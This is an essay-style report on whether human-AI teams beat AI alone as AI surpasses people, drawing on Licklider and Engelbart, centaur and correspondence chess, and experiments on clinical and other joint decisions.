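# AI as an aid to human thinking when AI far exceeds human ability

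## What it means for AI to augment human thinking

Intelligence augmentation, also called intelligence amplification, is the use of technology to help people think and solve problems better than they could unaided. Since about 1960 that technology has mostly been the computer, which for most of that time was less capable than the person using it. It calculated and retrieved things quickly, and the person did whatever needed judgment. This can no longer be assumed, because programs play chess, go and shogi far better than any person, and artificial intelligence (AI) has overtaken people at a growing list of other tasks. Someone who works with such a system will usually do better than they would alone. This is easy to confuse with the separate question of whether the person adds anything to what the system would have done alone.

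### A partnership with an end date

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology, using the example of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The larva feeds inside the tree, the tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and neither does well alone. Licklider wanted people and computers to depend on each other about that closely.

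Licklider distinguished this from two more familiar arrangements. In what an earlier writer had called "mechanically extended man", the person supplies the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, and the machine extends an arm or an eye. In a "humanly extended machine", engineers try to automate a whole job and keep people on for the functions they could not automate. Licklider remarked that the people in such a system "are there more to help than to be helped."

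Licklider based his case for symbiosis partly on a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting figures. He once spent several hours putting data from six experiments into comparable form, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but it suggested a division of labor in which computers would do the clerical work. People would set the goals, "at least in the early years," and would also frame hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle the rare situations that no programmer had foreseen.

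Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of the things people then thought only the brain could do, and he was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future. He argued for the partnership as the best use of the time before then. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left fifteen to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he wrote, but he expected those years to be the most creative in intellectual history. In one of the founding papers of the field, then, he described augmentation as a temporary stage, but he gave no way to tell when it would be over.

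Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the research institute SRI, defined the goal of augmentation in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it, including problems that had seemed insoluble. His example is an architect designing a building at a computer screen. The architect has already thought up the basic layouts and makes the decisions, while the computer, which Engelbart calls the "clerk", works out their consequences. It draws the hillside, shows the excavation, traces the future occupants' daily movements, and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

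Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and that person's tools, language and methods. In his account, the amplified intelligence belongs to this system, and the person's native intelligence doesn't increase. To show how much depends on the tools, he made one worse by tying a pencil to a brick and trying to write with it. His writing was slower, larger and less precise. He wondered what sort of record-keeping or extended argument a civilization with only brick-pencils would have managed, though its people's brains would have been as good as ours.

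In 1962, Douglas Engelbart judged augmentation by whether a person and a computer together would show "more of what can be called intelligence than an unaided human could." That was the obvious comparison at the time. In his example, an architect designs a building with the help of a computer, which he calls a "clerk." The clerk could not have designed the building without the architect, so there was no point in measuring its ability alone.

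### Three scores, three differences

Now there is a point. Give the same tasks to a person alone, to an AI alone, and to a human–AI team, meaning a person and an AI system that produce one answer together. The three scores yield three differences:

- **Augmentation** is the team's score minus the human's score.
- **Synergy** is the team's score minus the score of whichever of the two is better alone.
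- **Human contribution** is the team's score minus the AI's score. It can be negative.

Here is an invented example, with scores out of 100. The person stays the same while the AI improves.

| | Weak AI | Better AI | Far better AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human alone | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| AI alone | 50 | 70 | 95 |
| Team | 68 | 74 | 90 |
| Augmentation | 8 | 14 | 30 |
| Synergy | 8 | 4 | −5 |
| Human contribution | 18 | 4 | −5 |

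By the measure Engelbart used, augmentation steadily improves, as the person's gain from the AI rises from 8 points to 14 to 30. But in the last column, the result would be better if the person left the task to the AI. The team scores 90 and the AI alone scores 95, perhaps because the person sometimes overrules a right answer.

Augmentation equals the AI's lead over the person plus the human contribution, which in the last column is 35 + (−5) = 30. As the AI improves, its lead grows, and a big enough lead keeps augmentation positive even while the person makes the result worse. The figure of 30 is a correct comparison with the human baseline, but you can't tell from that figure whether the person is contributing.

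Synergy and human contribution are equal when the AI is better than the person. They differ only in the first column, where the person improves a weak AI by 18 points and the AI improves the person by 8.

A human-AI team can outperform both the human and the AI, which the literature often calls complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it in terms of the errors of the human, the AI and the team. Complementarity is possible because the team's answer need not match either member's. Two numerical estimates that err in opposite directions can have an average close to the truth, and in a sorting task the human and the AI may, through discussion, agree on a category that neither had proposed. For this to help, each has to contribute something the other lacks.

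The right measure depends on the alternatives. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) points out that most people who see promise in human–AI teams assume the team should beat both members, which is synergy, since otherwise one would just use the better member. Augmentation is the sensible measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, because using the AI alone is then not an option. The paper also makes an exception for work where rare errors are extremely harmful, such as reading scans or setting bail. A person who prevents a few disasters may be worth including even if the AI is more accurate on average, and this benefit does not show in average scores like those in the table above. It is close to the job Licklider reserved for people in very improbable situations.

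Measuring what people contribute is the most direct test of whether they still matter to a result. For research on AI itself, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes running human-only, AI-only and mixed teams on the same tasks and reporting the gaps in performance. A win for the mixed team would mean that people still add value, though what kind of value depends on the set-up. If the people mostly reviewed the AI's work, the win would be evidence that human review improves it, but it would not be evidence about oversight if people and AI worked on tasks in parallel and hardly interacted.

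Researchers use these terms inconsistently, so a reported gain is hard to interpret without knowing its baseline. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, and calls this synergy. The comparison is with the human alone, so in the terms used here the gain is augmentation. It persisted when the AI was weaker than the typical solo participant, and on items the AI could not solve alone, so people were evidently not just copying answers. The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Across pooled experiments, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found positive augmentation but negative synergy on average.

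### Better people or better processes

All three differences describe work that somebody did with the AI switched on. They leave open what the person can do afterwards.

Jarrahi (2026), in *What Is Being Augmented by AI*, distinguishes "process augmentation", which makes work faster, cheaper or better, from "human augmentation", which is lasting growth in a person's knowledge, judgment and ability to act. (Vaccaro and colleagues use "human augmentation" differently, to mean any gain over the human alone.) In his example, someone has an AI proofread an email. The email improves, but that isn't evidence that the writer has improved. If the writer accepts the changes without understanding them, the next email they write unaided will be no better. A writer who compares the versions and asks why a sentence changed might learn something. Jarrahi does not think every routine email should become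 a lesson, and that seems right.

AI can improve people's performance while they use it but leave them performing worse without it. Jarrahi cites a randomized study of high school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, in which students who practiced with an AI tool did better during practice than students who practiced without AI, but did worse on an exam taken immediately afterward without the tool.

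Skill loss, the decline in what people can do unaided, can show up in the data as a bigger benefit from AI. Suppose the person in the invented example, who scored 60 unaided, scores only 50 after some years of relying on the far better AI, while the team still scores 90. Augmentation, measured against the person's current unaided score, has risen from 30 to 40. To detect the skill loss, a researcher needs the person's unaided score from before those years, or a comparison group that never used the AI.

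### How far is "far"?

In this report, an AI is superhuman at a task if it is better at that task than the best people. This doesn't imply anything about its ability at other tasks, or about how much better than people it is. Games offer an unusually clear scale for measuring that margin.

The Elo system, which the chess master Arpad Elo devised for rating players, turns a difference in rating into a prediction. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

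1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A gap of 200 points gives the stronger player 0.76, a gap of 400 gives about 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 0.99. At 800 points, then, the weaker player can expect about one point from a hundred games, which might be two draws and 98 losses.

Now let a program that is already 800 points above the best human gain another 400. Against that human, its expected score creeps from 0.990 to 0.999, which is less than one extra point per hundred games. Against its own earlier version, the new program would expect to take 91 points out of a hundred. The improvement is as large as the one that carries a program from level with the champion to crushing the champion, and the champion is in no position to notice it. (Ratings are comparable only within the pool of players that produced them,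 so gaps between engines and people who never meet deserve some caution.)

The same problem appears sooner on an exam marked out of 100. Vaccaro and colleagues note in their 2024 review that gains usually get harder to make as performance nears its upper bound, and they suggest rescaling scores non-linearly when this happens. One way is to treat exam scores as expected scores and run the Elo formula backwards to get rating gaps. Scores of 95, 99 and 99.9 percent then correspond to gaps of roughly 510, 800 and 1,200 points, so small gains near the top of the exam are large gains in Elo points.

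The ceiling also affects how to interpret a human's contribution. If an AI scores 95 out of 100, even a perfect human partner can add only 5 points, while a bad one can take away far more. But raising the score from 95 to 97.5 halves the errors, which may matter much more than a 2.5-point gain suggests. Most thinking has no opponent and no agreed rating, so "far exceeds" remains a loose expression there.

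Some people object to calling AI superhuman. The philosopher Shannon Vallor raised the objection with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a conference in 2023 and developed it in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024). Vallor argues that superhuman means "human, but more so". Nobody calls an airplane or a cheetah superhuman for being faster than us. Superman is superhuman because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, only more intensely, and not because he can lift heavy things, which a forklift can also do. Bengio uses the word for AI that outperforms people at a "vast array of tasks", and Vallor objects that this makes a human being into "a particularly versatile task-completion machine."

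The reply is that the claim concerns only the task. Calling a program superhuman at chess means that it beats the best people at chess, whether or not it has an inner life. Vallor would presumably accept the chess result, just as she accepts that airplanes are fast. I think the reply succeeds as a defense of the measurement...

but it leaves part of the objection standing, because a score registers only what somebody chose to score. Vallor complains that schools have come to train children to produce expected answers to test questions. An AI that raised those test scores would count as augmentation even if the children learned less.

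### Human period, cyborg period, AI period

Licklider's interim could begin and end at different times in different fields. In 2023, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar divided the arrival of powerful AI into a separate transition for each field, with up to three periods in each. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, though AI eventually becomes slightly helpful. In the cyborg period, people and AI are at least comparably powerful but have different strengths, so teams of both outperform either alone. In the AI period, AI is far ahead, teams do about as well as AI alone, and the human contribution is "negligible to negative."

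In terms of the invented example, synergy is positive in the cyborg period, and the AI period begins roughly when the human contribution reaches zero. Chess has been through the whole sequence. Human–AI teams once won at chess, and Kulveit and Hadshar place it in the AI period along with go and shogi. They placed visual art, programming and trading in the cyborg period when they wrote. They acknowledge that some fields may never reach the AI period, and others may pass through the cyborg period very quickly or skip it.

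Kulveit and Hadshar argue mainly that even a brief cyborg period may be decisive. People working with AI can do more than before, so they have more influence over what comes next. They also have a better view than anyone before them of what very advanced AI will look like, and they will probably make the key decisions about deploying it. Once AI is clearly more powerful than people, it may be too late to change course. Kulveit and Hadshar do not assume that people will use the opportunity well, since the added power could go into coordination and safety research, or it could widen inequalities between people and speed up dangerous projects.

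The order of the transitions matters for the same reason. If AI helps people coordinate better before it takes over AI research, they may be able to bargain over limits on AI while they still have the upper hand. If AI takes over research first, they may have much less time to do so.

The argument that the cyborg period is decisive is stronger than the argument that it is short. Kulveit and Hadshar say that global supply chains have been in a cyborg period for decades, and they present a short period as possible, not inevitable. This leaves the length about as open as Licklider left it. It is also hard to tell from published experiments which period a field is in, because that requires a score for the AI working alone, which researchers seldom report. Of the 1,955 comparisons that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2026, only 171 included one.

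## Chess teams of people and engines

Chess has the longest record of people and computers playing as a team, and every game has a score. The record starts in León, Spain, in June 1998, a year after the world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. Kasparov wanted to know what would happen if people played alongside the machines. He and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played six games, each using a PC with a chess engine. An engine is a program that searches possible continuations and scores the resulting positions. The players could consult their engines during play but chose their own moves. Chess players later called such a team a centaur.

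The engine took care of tactics, the short forcing sequences in which one oversight loses a piece. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that this left him and Topalov free to concentrate on strategy. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. He attributes the draw to the engines canceling his advantage in calculating tactics. Six hurried games are too few to prove this, though an engine plausibly helps most where a player is weakest. We also can't tell from the León match whether either man played better than his engine would have alone, because no engine played alone.

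### Two amateurs and three computers

Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online "freestyle" tournaments, usually called the PAL/CSS events. Entrants could use any help they liked, including several engines, databases and human colleagues, or let an engine play by itself. Grandmasters with powerful hardware entered, as did the operators of Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess.

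Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won the first event using three ordinary PCs. Cramton was a school sports coach and Stephen a database administrator. Their US ratings were 1685 and just under 1400, and according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), some of the grandmasters in the field were 1,000 points stronger. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 points lower can expect to score about one point in 300 games. They won the final 2½ to 1½ against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had engines and the help of a strong colleague. People speculated that Kasparov was secretly helping them, which he denied.

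Kasparov concluded that process had mattered most. Weak players with a machine and a good process had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong players with a machine and a worse process.

Cramton and Stephen describe that process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked about three candidate moves, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each then explored different lines, and when one found something promising, they compared how the engines scored it, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They had studied how each engine evaluated particular types of position, so they had some idea which to trust when the two disagreed. At move 23 of the game that decided the final, nearly every engine ranked the same quiet pawn move first. Cramton and Stephen overruled the engines and moved their queen, because Dobrov would then have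 to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns.

The pair did much of their work before the game. Stephen had tested that opening in hundreds of games against engines, and he took the pawn advance at move 16 from a correspondence game he had found months earlier. They chose their move order by guessing which reply Dobrov would play without much thought, since he did not usually play that defense. Dobrov was soon spending two or three minutes on each move while the pair were still following their preparation.

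They also listed their weaknesses. In very complicated positions they could not work through the engines' suggestions in the time allowed, and they nearly lost one earlier match because of this.

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) note in *Modeling the Centaur* that Sebastian Krakowski, Johannes Luger and Sebastian Raisch later compared the same people's results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments and found no correspondence between them. That supports Kasparov's view that a good centaur player need not be a top chess player. But the winning process in 2005 still required chess knowledge. Cramton and Stephen researched openings, proposed moves and judged when the engines were wrong, and a careful operator who knew nothing about the game could have done none of this. The final was also close, with one win and three draws.

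### Did the teams beat the engines?

The PAL/CSS events are the main evidence that teams of people and engines could beat the best engines of the time. Shoresh and Loewenstein write that a centaur team consistently took first place, although engines were already stronger than any person. The tournament reports show a less consistent pattern.

In the 2005 Freestyle tournament, only one quarter-finalist was an engine playing without human help. It had qualified when the Hydra machines had not, but a grandmaster with a weaker machine then completely outclassed it, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006) describes the winner of the second event, Zor-Champ, as a team "driven by the program Hydra", which leaves unclear how much the people contributed. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle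 Tournament* (2007) reports that in June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing by itself finished first among 112 entrants in the stage before the final. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, won the final.

Placings like these depend on hardware and luck as well as the people's skill. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan tried to avoid this problem by judging the moves instead of the results. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) collected 4,374 performances, each of at least 100 moves, by freestyle teams, engines and correspondence players, and used the engine Stockfish 4 to analyze the positions. An earlier version of the study had used Rybka 3, which might have made many of the teams look better than they were, because they had played with earlier versions of Rybka. Stockfish 4 came out in 2013, five years after the last PAL/CSS event, so the teams at those events could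 not have used it.

Regan used three measures of quality:

- **Move-matching** is the percentage of moves that agree with Stockfish's choice.
- **Raw error** is the average amount, in Stockfish's scoring, that a player gives away per move.
- **Scaled error** adjusts this for how far ahead one side already is, since players give away more in lopsided positions.

For the years 2005 to 2008, he compared 850 freestyle performances with about the same number by engines alone. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have held about half of the top places. Ranked by move-matching, the teams held 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On the two error measures, they held slightly less than half.

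These results are compatible because average error depends on both how often a player disagrees with Stockfish and how much it loses each time. Suppose a team disagrees on 30 percent of its moves and loses 0.20 of a pawn each time, while an engine disagrees on 40 percent and loses 0.15. Both lose an average of 0.06 of a pawn per move, although the team matches Stockfish more often. People who usually followed good advice and occasionally overruled it badly would produce this pattern.

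Some of the teams' lead in move-matching may come from polling engines rather than from human judgment. A team that consults several engines will tend to play moves on which they agree, and a later engine is likely to agree too. The teams' shortfall on error may be due to having less time to think. Regan traces the shortfall to CEGT, a series of matches between engines, whose results were much better on these measures than those of other computer events. CEGT engines had up to three and a half hours each per game, while each side in a 60-move freestyle game had between 75 minutes and two hours.

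Regan's figures suggest that freestyle teams played at about the level of the best engines, with an advantage on one of three measures. They don't show how much the people contributed, because that would require running each team's engines on the same computers without them. But the figures are evidence against the idea that people were already making their engines' play much worse by 2008, since the teams should then have done visibly worse.

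### Engines finish first

The economist Tyler Cowen made freestyle chess widely known as a model for the future of work in *Average Is Over* (2013). That same year, he and others already struggled to see any major advantage of teams over engines alone, and doubted that an advantage would last much longer. In May 2017 Kasparov still maintained that a team with a suitable operator could beat the strongest computer. That month an engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle event with $20,000 in prizes, and the best human-engine team came third.

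In 2005 the only engine playing without human help was hopelessly outplayed, but by 2017 an engine could win the event even though the teams had equally modern engines to consult. Still, this was a single tournament, and third place was not a heavy defeat for the teams.

Computers also took over the job of choosing between engines. In *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen writes that the human in a centaur team had mostly decided which program to follow when the programs disagreed. In his account, engines had for years been so strong that this no longer made sense. The choice mattered again once there were engines built on different principles, but now a program made it. Tom Zahavy and colleagues at DeepMind combined up to ten systems built from the company's program AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy. With no person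 choosing between them, the combined system played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on puzzles that are very hard for ordinary engines.

### Correspondence chess

Freestyle games lasted a couple of hours, but correspondence chess players have days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, even in its world championship, so in practice the serious entrants are human–AI teams. If a person can still add something to an engine's play, it should show up in these games.

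For a long time, human judgment could improve on an engine's choices in correspondence chess. Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world championship in 2022, gives two examples in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). In the first, a published opening book recommended castling at move 21, which would have led to an endgame with Edwards a pawn up. The engines of the time approved. But the two sides' bishops would have been on opposite colors, so the defender could have held the draw by blocking the dark squares. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a different endgame, which he won more than 50 moves later.

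This is an example of the horizon effect, which Cramton and Stephen had also named as the engines' main weakness. An engine searches a limited number of moves ahead and scores the position where it stops. If the extra pawn is still on the board there, the engine counts it as an advantage, even when further play could never turn it into a win. A person who knows that such endgames are drawn doesn't need to search that far.

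Edwards's second example is a bishop move he found while preparing for a 2017 tournament. Both people and engines had missed it because it seems at first to lose a piece. Edwards confirmed it with engines and used it to beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion. A month after that game ended, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different move.

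These games show that a person could still improve on the engine about a decade after the last PAL/CSS event. They are a winner's favorites, so they don't show how often this happened. Edwards did his best work before play began, much as Stephen had.

He thinks neural-network engines have since closed most of these openings. The fifth world champion, Hans Berliner, finished in the 1960s with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd final with two wins and no losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. In another game from that final, against Sergey Osipov, he had a four-step plan to lure a black pawn down the board and then attack on the other side. He took 37 moves to get the pawn far enough for the next step. He believed he could force it further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which makes the game a draw under the rules.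 He tried something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

The next final had no wins except by default. According to the ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025), 126 of the 136 games were draws. The other ten were Aleksandr Dronov's unfinished games, which his opponents won by default after the former champion died during the tournament. Those ten opponents share the title. The remaining six players had already drawn with him and finished half a point behind.

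The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players. Tani (2026) writes in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54 percent of its games had finished by late August 2026 and that "unfortunately" all of them were draws. Even so, entries for the preliminary round rose by almost 23 percent from the year before.

### Why nobody wins

These draws have at least two possible explanations. The players may contribute nothing and only pass on the moves of equally strong engines. Alternatively, if careful play from the opening position leads to a draw and every entrant has an engine that defends almost perfectly, a player may find better moves than the engine and still only draw. Edwards's game against Osipov could be an example of this, if he was right about his plan.

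The correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel writes in *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) that a draw rate of 98 percent is typical of many tournaments. A team that won every one of its decisive games in such a tournament would score 51 percent, an advantage of 7 points by the Elo formula. With 16 games each, most players would finish a championship without a decisive game, so the results could not reliably distinguish even a real advantage of this size from chance.

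More tournaments of the same kind won't distinguish between the two explanations. A tournament could do so by including engines without people and starting games from unbalanced positions, with each entrant playing both sides. If the teams then outscored the lone engines on equal hardware, the people would be contributing something that doesn't show in ordinary games.

Nickel has organized a partial test of whether the old scoring hides differences in players' skill. In November 2025, 13 strong correspondence players were to begin 78 games under a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. A win counts 5–0. A draw counts 3–1 in favor of the player who ends with more material, or 2–2 if neither has more. This makes finer differences visible, and if the same players kept coming out ahead, that would suggest the old scoring had hidden their skill. But no engine is playing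 alone for comparison, so their lead might also reflect better computers.

One of Nickel's readers objects that the side with more material doesn't always have the better winning chances, and expects players to become more cautious and stop making sacrifices. Rutar expects livelier play from White, who will have less reason to choose a dull opening when an equal draw is a success for Black. Another reader asks why correspondence chess is needed when engine tournaments do the same thing without people.

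### Can a much weaker partner help?

David Shoresh and Yonatan Loewenstein studied the question using simulated teams, which can play thousands of games. They replaced the human with Maia, a program trained only on human games to imitate human moves, at a rating of 1900. Its partner was Leela, a program that had learned by playing against itself. The team played any move the two agreed on, and a "manager" chose between their moves when they disagreed. The team's opponent was Stockfish, and it scored 1 for a win and one half for a draw.

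In the first experiment Maia and Leela were about equally strong. These are the scores over 1,000 games:

| Player or manager | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team, expert manager with shallow search | 0.48 |
| Team, best result with a deeper-searching expert | 0.50 |
| Team, trained manager | 0.54 |
| Team, oracle | 0.80 |

The expert manager was a stronger version of Stockfish, which rated the two proposed moves and chose the one it rated higher. Making it stronger hardly helped the team. At its deepest setting, it would have scored 0.94 playing the game itself, but the team it managed scored only about 0.50. This is probably because an expert rates each move as if it would play the rest of the game, when Maia and Leela will actually play it. The trained manager was not given the proposed moves. It chose between the partners based on the board position,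 having learned from results which one to rely on in which positions.

For each disagreement, the oracle played out the competing moves against the actual opponent and chose the one that turned out better. No real player could do this, so Shoresh and Loewenstein use the oracle to estimate how much there was to gain from choosing well.

They then replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions, and strengthened the opponent to match. With the first version, the expert and the trained manager still produced teams that beat Leela alone, but with the two stronger versions neither did. The oracle still did considerably better than Leela alone, while giving Maia only a few of the decisions. So Maia could still contribute useful moves, but they were rare, and the practical managers couldn't find them.

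This is evidence that a much weaker partner could still contribute something, though how much is uncertain. An oracle that can try both moves against the real opponent would benefit from almost any second suggestion, including some that weren't distinctively human. The experiment had no non-human partner of Maia's strength for comparison, and no people took part. Leela also played without searching ahead, and a tournament engine that does search would probably find some of Maia's good moves on its own.

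The manager had learned to give more weight to pieces under attack, although nobody had taught it the rules of chess. From this, Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that choosing between partners takes some knowledge of the subject, though not more than the partners have. They advise people not to give up learning a field just because machines have become better at it.

### How much follows from chess

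The best-known argument that chess is a warning comes from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a Reddit comment that avturchin (2018) reposted on the forum LessWrong as *Gwern about centaurs*. The repost's headline states a general law that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than ten years, but the comment itself is about games. Gwern writes that the era of centaurs (human-machine teams) in chess lasted "barely a decade" and thinks it would have been shorter if companies had kept up serious research on computer chess after Deep Blue. Gwern thinks the era lasted a year at best in go. Go professionals might have caught the errors that lost DeepMind's AlphaGo a game against Lee Sedol in 2016, but by the next year its successor was so far ahead that a human partner would have made it play worse. Gwern calls it irresponsible of Cowen and Kasparov to have offered centaurs as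 a reason not to worry about jobs.

Gwern's dates are roughly right for fast chess. The PAL/CSS events stopped about ten years after León, and an engine won the Ultimate Challenge less than ten years after that. People remained useful for longer in slow chess. If Edwards's account of his own games is accurate, people with days to think were still finding things that engines missed some 20 years after León.

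A commenter called norswap objected that one can't easily generalize from games with limited options and full information to all human activity. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have written books making that generalization when it suited them. This is a fair complaint about Cowen and Kasparov, but it doesn't answer norswap's objection, which applies as much now that the teams aren't winning as it did when they were.

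An important limit of the comparison with chess may be that the rules of chess define what counts as winning. A program can therefore play itself millions of times and learn from every result, and a human partner can contribute only better moves. Licklider had also wanted people to set the goals and choose the criteria. Nobody on a chess team has that job, so the chess record can't show how long people would remain useful in it. The lack of hidden information in chess is probably a less important limit. Kasparov contrasted chess with poker, where players conceal their cards and bluff, but observed in 2010 that computers were already improving against strong poker players too.

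## Experiments on joint decisions, and a model of when people stop helping

In a laboratory, unlike at a chess tournament, researchers can easily give the same task to people, to an AI system, and to people working with that system. For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well all three performed. Their search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons.

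The tasks ranged from classifying images to writing code, so the raw scores weren't comparable. The researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If it is 10 points and teams average 5 points more than people alone, *g* is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average team would beat about 69 percent of the people working alone.

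Average augmentation was 0.64, and average synergy was −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, teams did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The synergy figure stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when the researchers left out papers or experiments one at a time, so it doesn't depend on any single one. The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies in which teams beat people alone were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for synergy.

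### Who was better alone

These averages combine very different results. Where people were better than the AI, synergy was +0.46. Where the AI was better, it was −0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an earlier study by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. These are two of them:

| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird images |
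| --- | --- | --- |
| Human alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Team | 69% | 90% |
| Augmentation | 14 | 9 |
| Synergy | −4 | 9 |
| Human contribution | −4 | 17 |

Augmentation was larger for the hotel reviews, where people made the result worse than the AI's own.

The teams could have done better on the hotel reviews. If the person's mistakes and the AI's were independent, at least one of them would have been right about 88 percent of the time, and a team that always knew which to believe could have matched that. The same calculation gives 95 percent for the birds, and the teams came close to that. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is a guess, but it fits these two cases.

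In the comparisons where the AI was better, augmentation averaged 0.74. Together with the synergy of −0.54, this implies that teams closed a little over half of the gap between the human's score and the AI's, though the estimate is rough because the two figures are separate averages. People took some of the AI's advice but would have scored higher if they had taken all of it.

Synergy also varied with the type of task. It was −0.27 in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 in creation tasks, such as writing text or making images. The difference is statistically significant, which is decent evidence that teams did relatively better at creation than at decisions. The evidence that teams beat both of their members at creation is weak, because the gain comes from only 34 comparisons and is not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from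 −0.09 to 0.48.

Vaccaro and colleagues think creative tasks divide into parts more naturally than decisions do. A person can supply the idea for an image while the AI fills in the routine detail, but in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Another possibility is that the AI of the time was worse at creating things, which would put these tasks among those where people alone did better than the AI alone. The researchers had too few studies to tell these explanations apart.

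In more than 95 percent of the human–AI systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average synergy of +0.22 is too uncertain to interpret. The review therefore offers little evidence about other arrangements. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that most of the experiments predate today's leading language models and often used simple classifiers. The effect sizes may not hold for current systems. The link between synergy and whether the person or the AI performs better alone probably matters more now, because AI outperforms people at many more tasks.

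### Overruling the AI

People over-rely on an AI when they follow its wrong advice, often without checking it, and under-rely on it when they reject advice that is right. A better AI can make over-reliance worse. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

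If a person always accepts the AI's answer, the team scores exactly what the AI scores. It can only do better or worse when the person overrules the AI. In a yes-or-no task, each correct overruling adds one right answer to the AI's total and each mistaken one takes one away. So the human contribution is the number of correct overrulings minus the number of mistaken ones, divided by the number of cases. (This assumes that people keep any answer on which they and the AI agree.)

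*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a result of this kind. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and they don't change answers they already agree on, synergy requires the person to be right more often than wrong when overruling the AI. The paper checks this against seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. The last two columns count the cases in which clinicians kept their own answer after the AI disagreed.

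| Task | Human | AI | Team | Correct overrulings | Mistaken overrulings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
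| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Synergy appeared in none of the first four, where the AI was better alone, and in all of the last three, where the clinicians were better alone.

Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less ready to correct it. By their own counts, though, clinicians in the failed teams were quite ready to correct the AI. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 64 to 90 percent in the three successes. In the bleeding-risk study, where the figure was 85 percent, clinicians also kept 63 percent of their wrong answers when the AI was right, which is a different problem, under-reliance. It may also matter that all four failures used a simulated AI, while two of the three successes used a real one.

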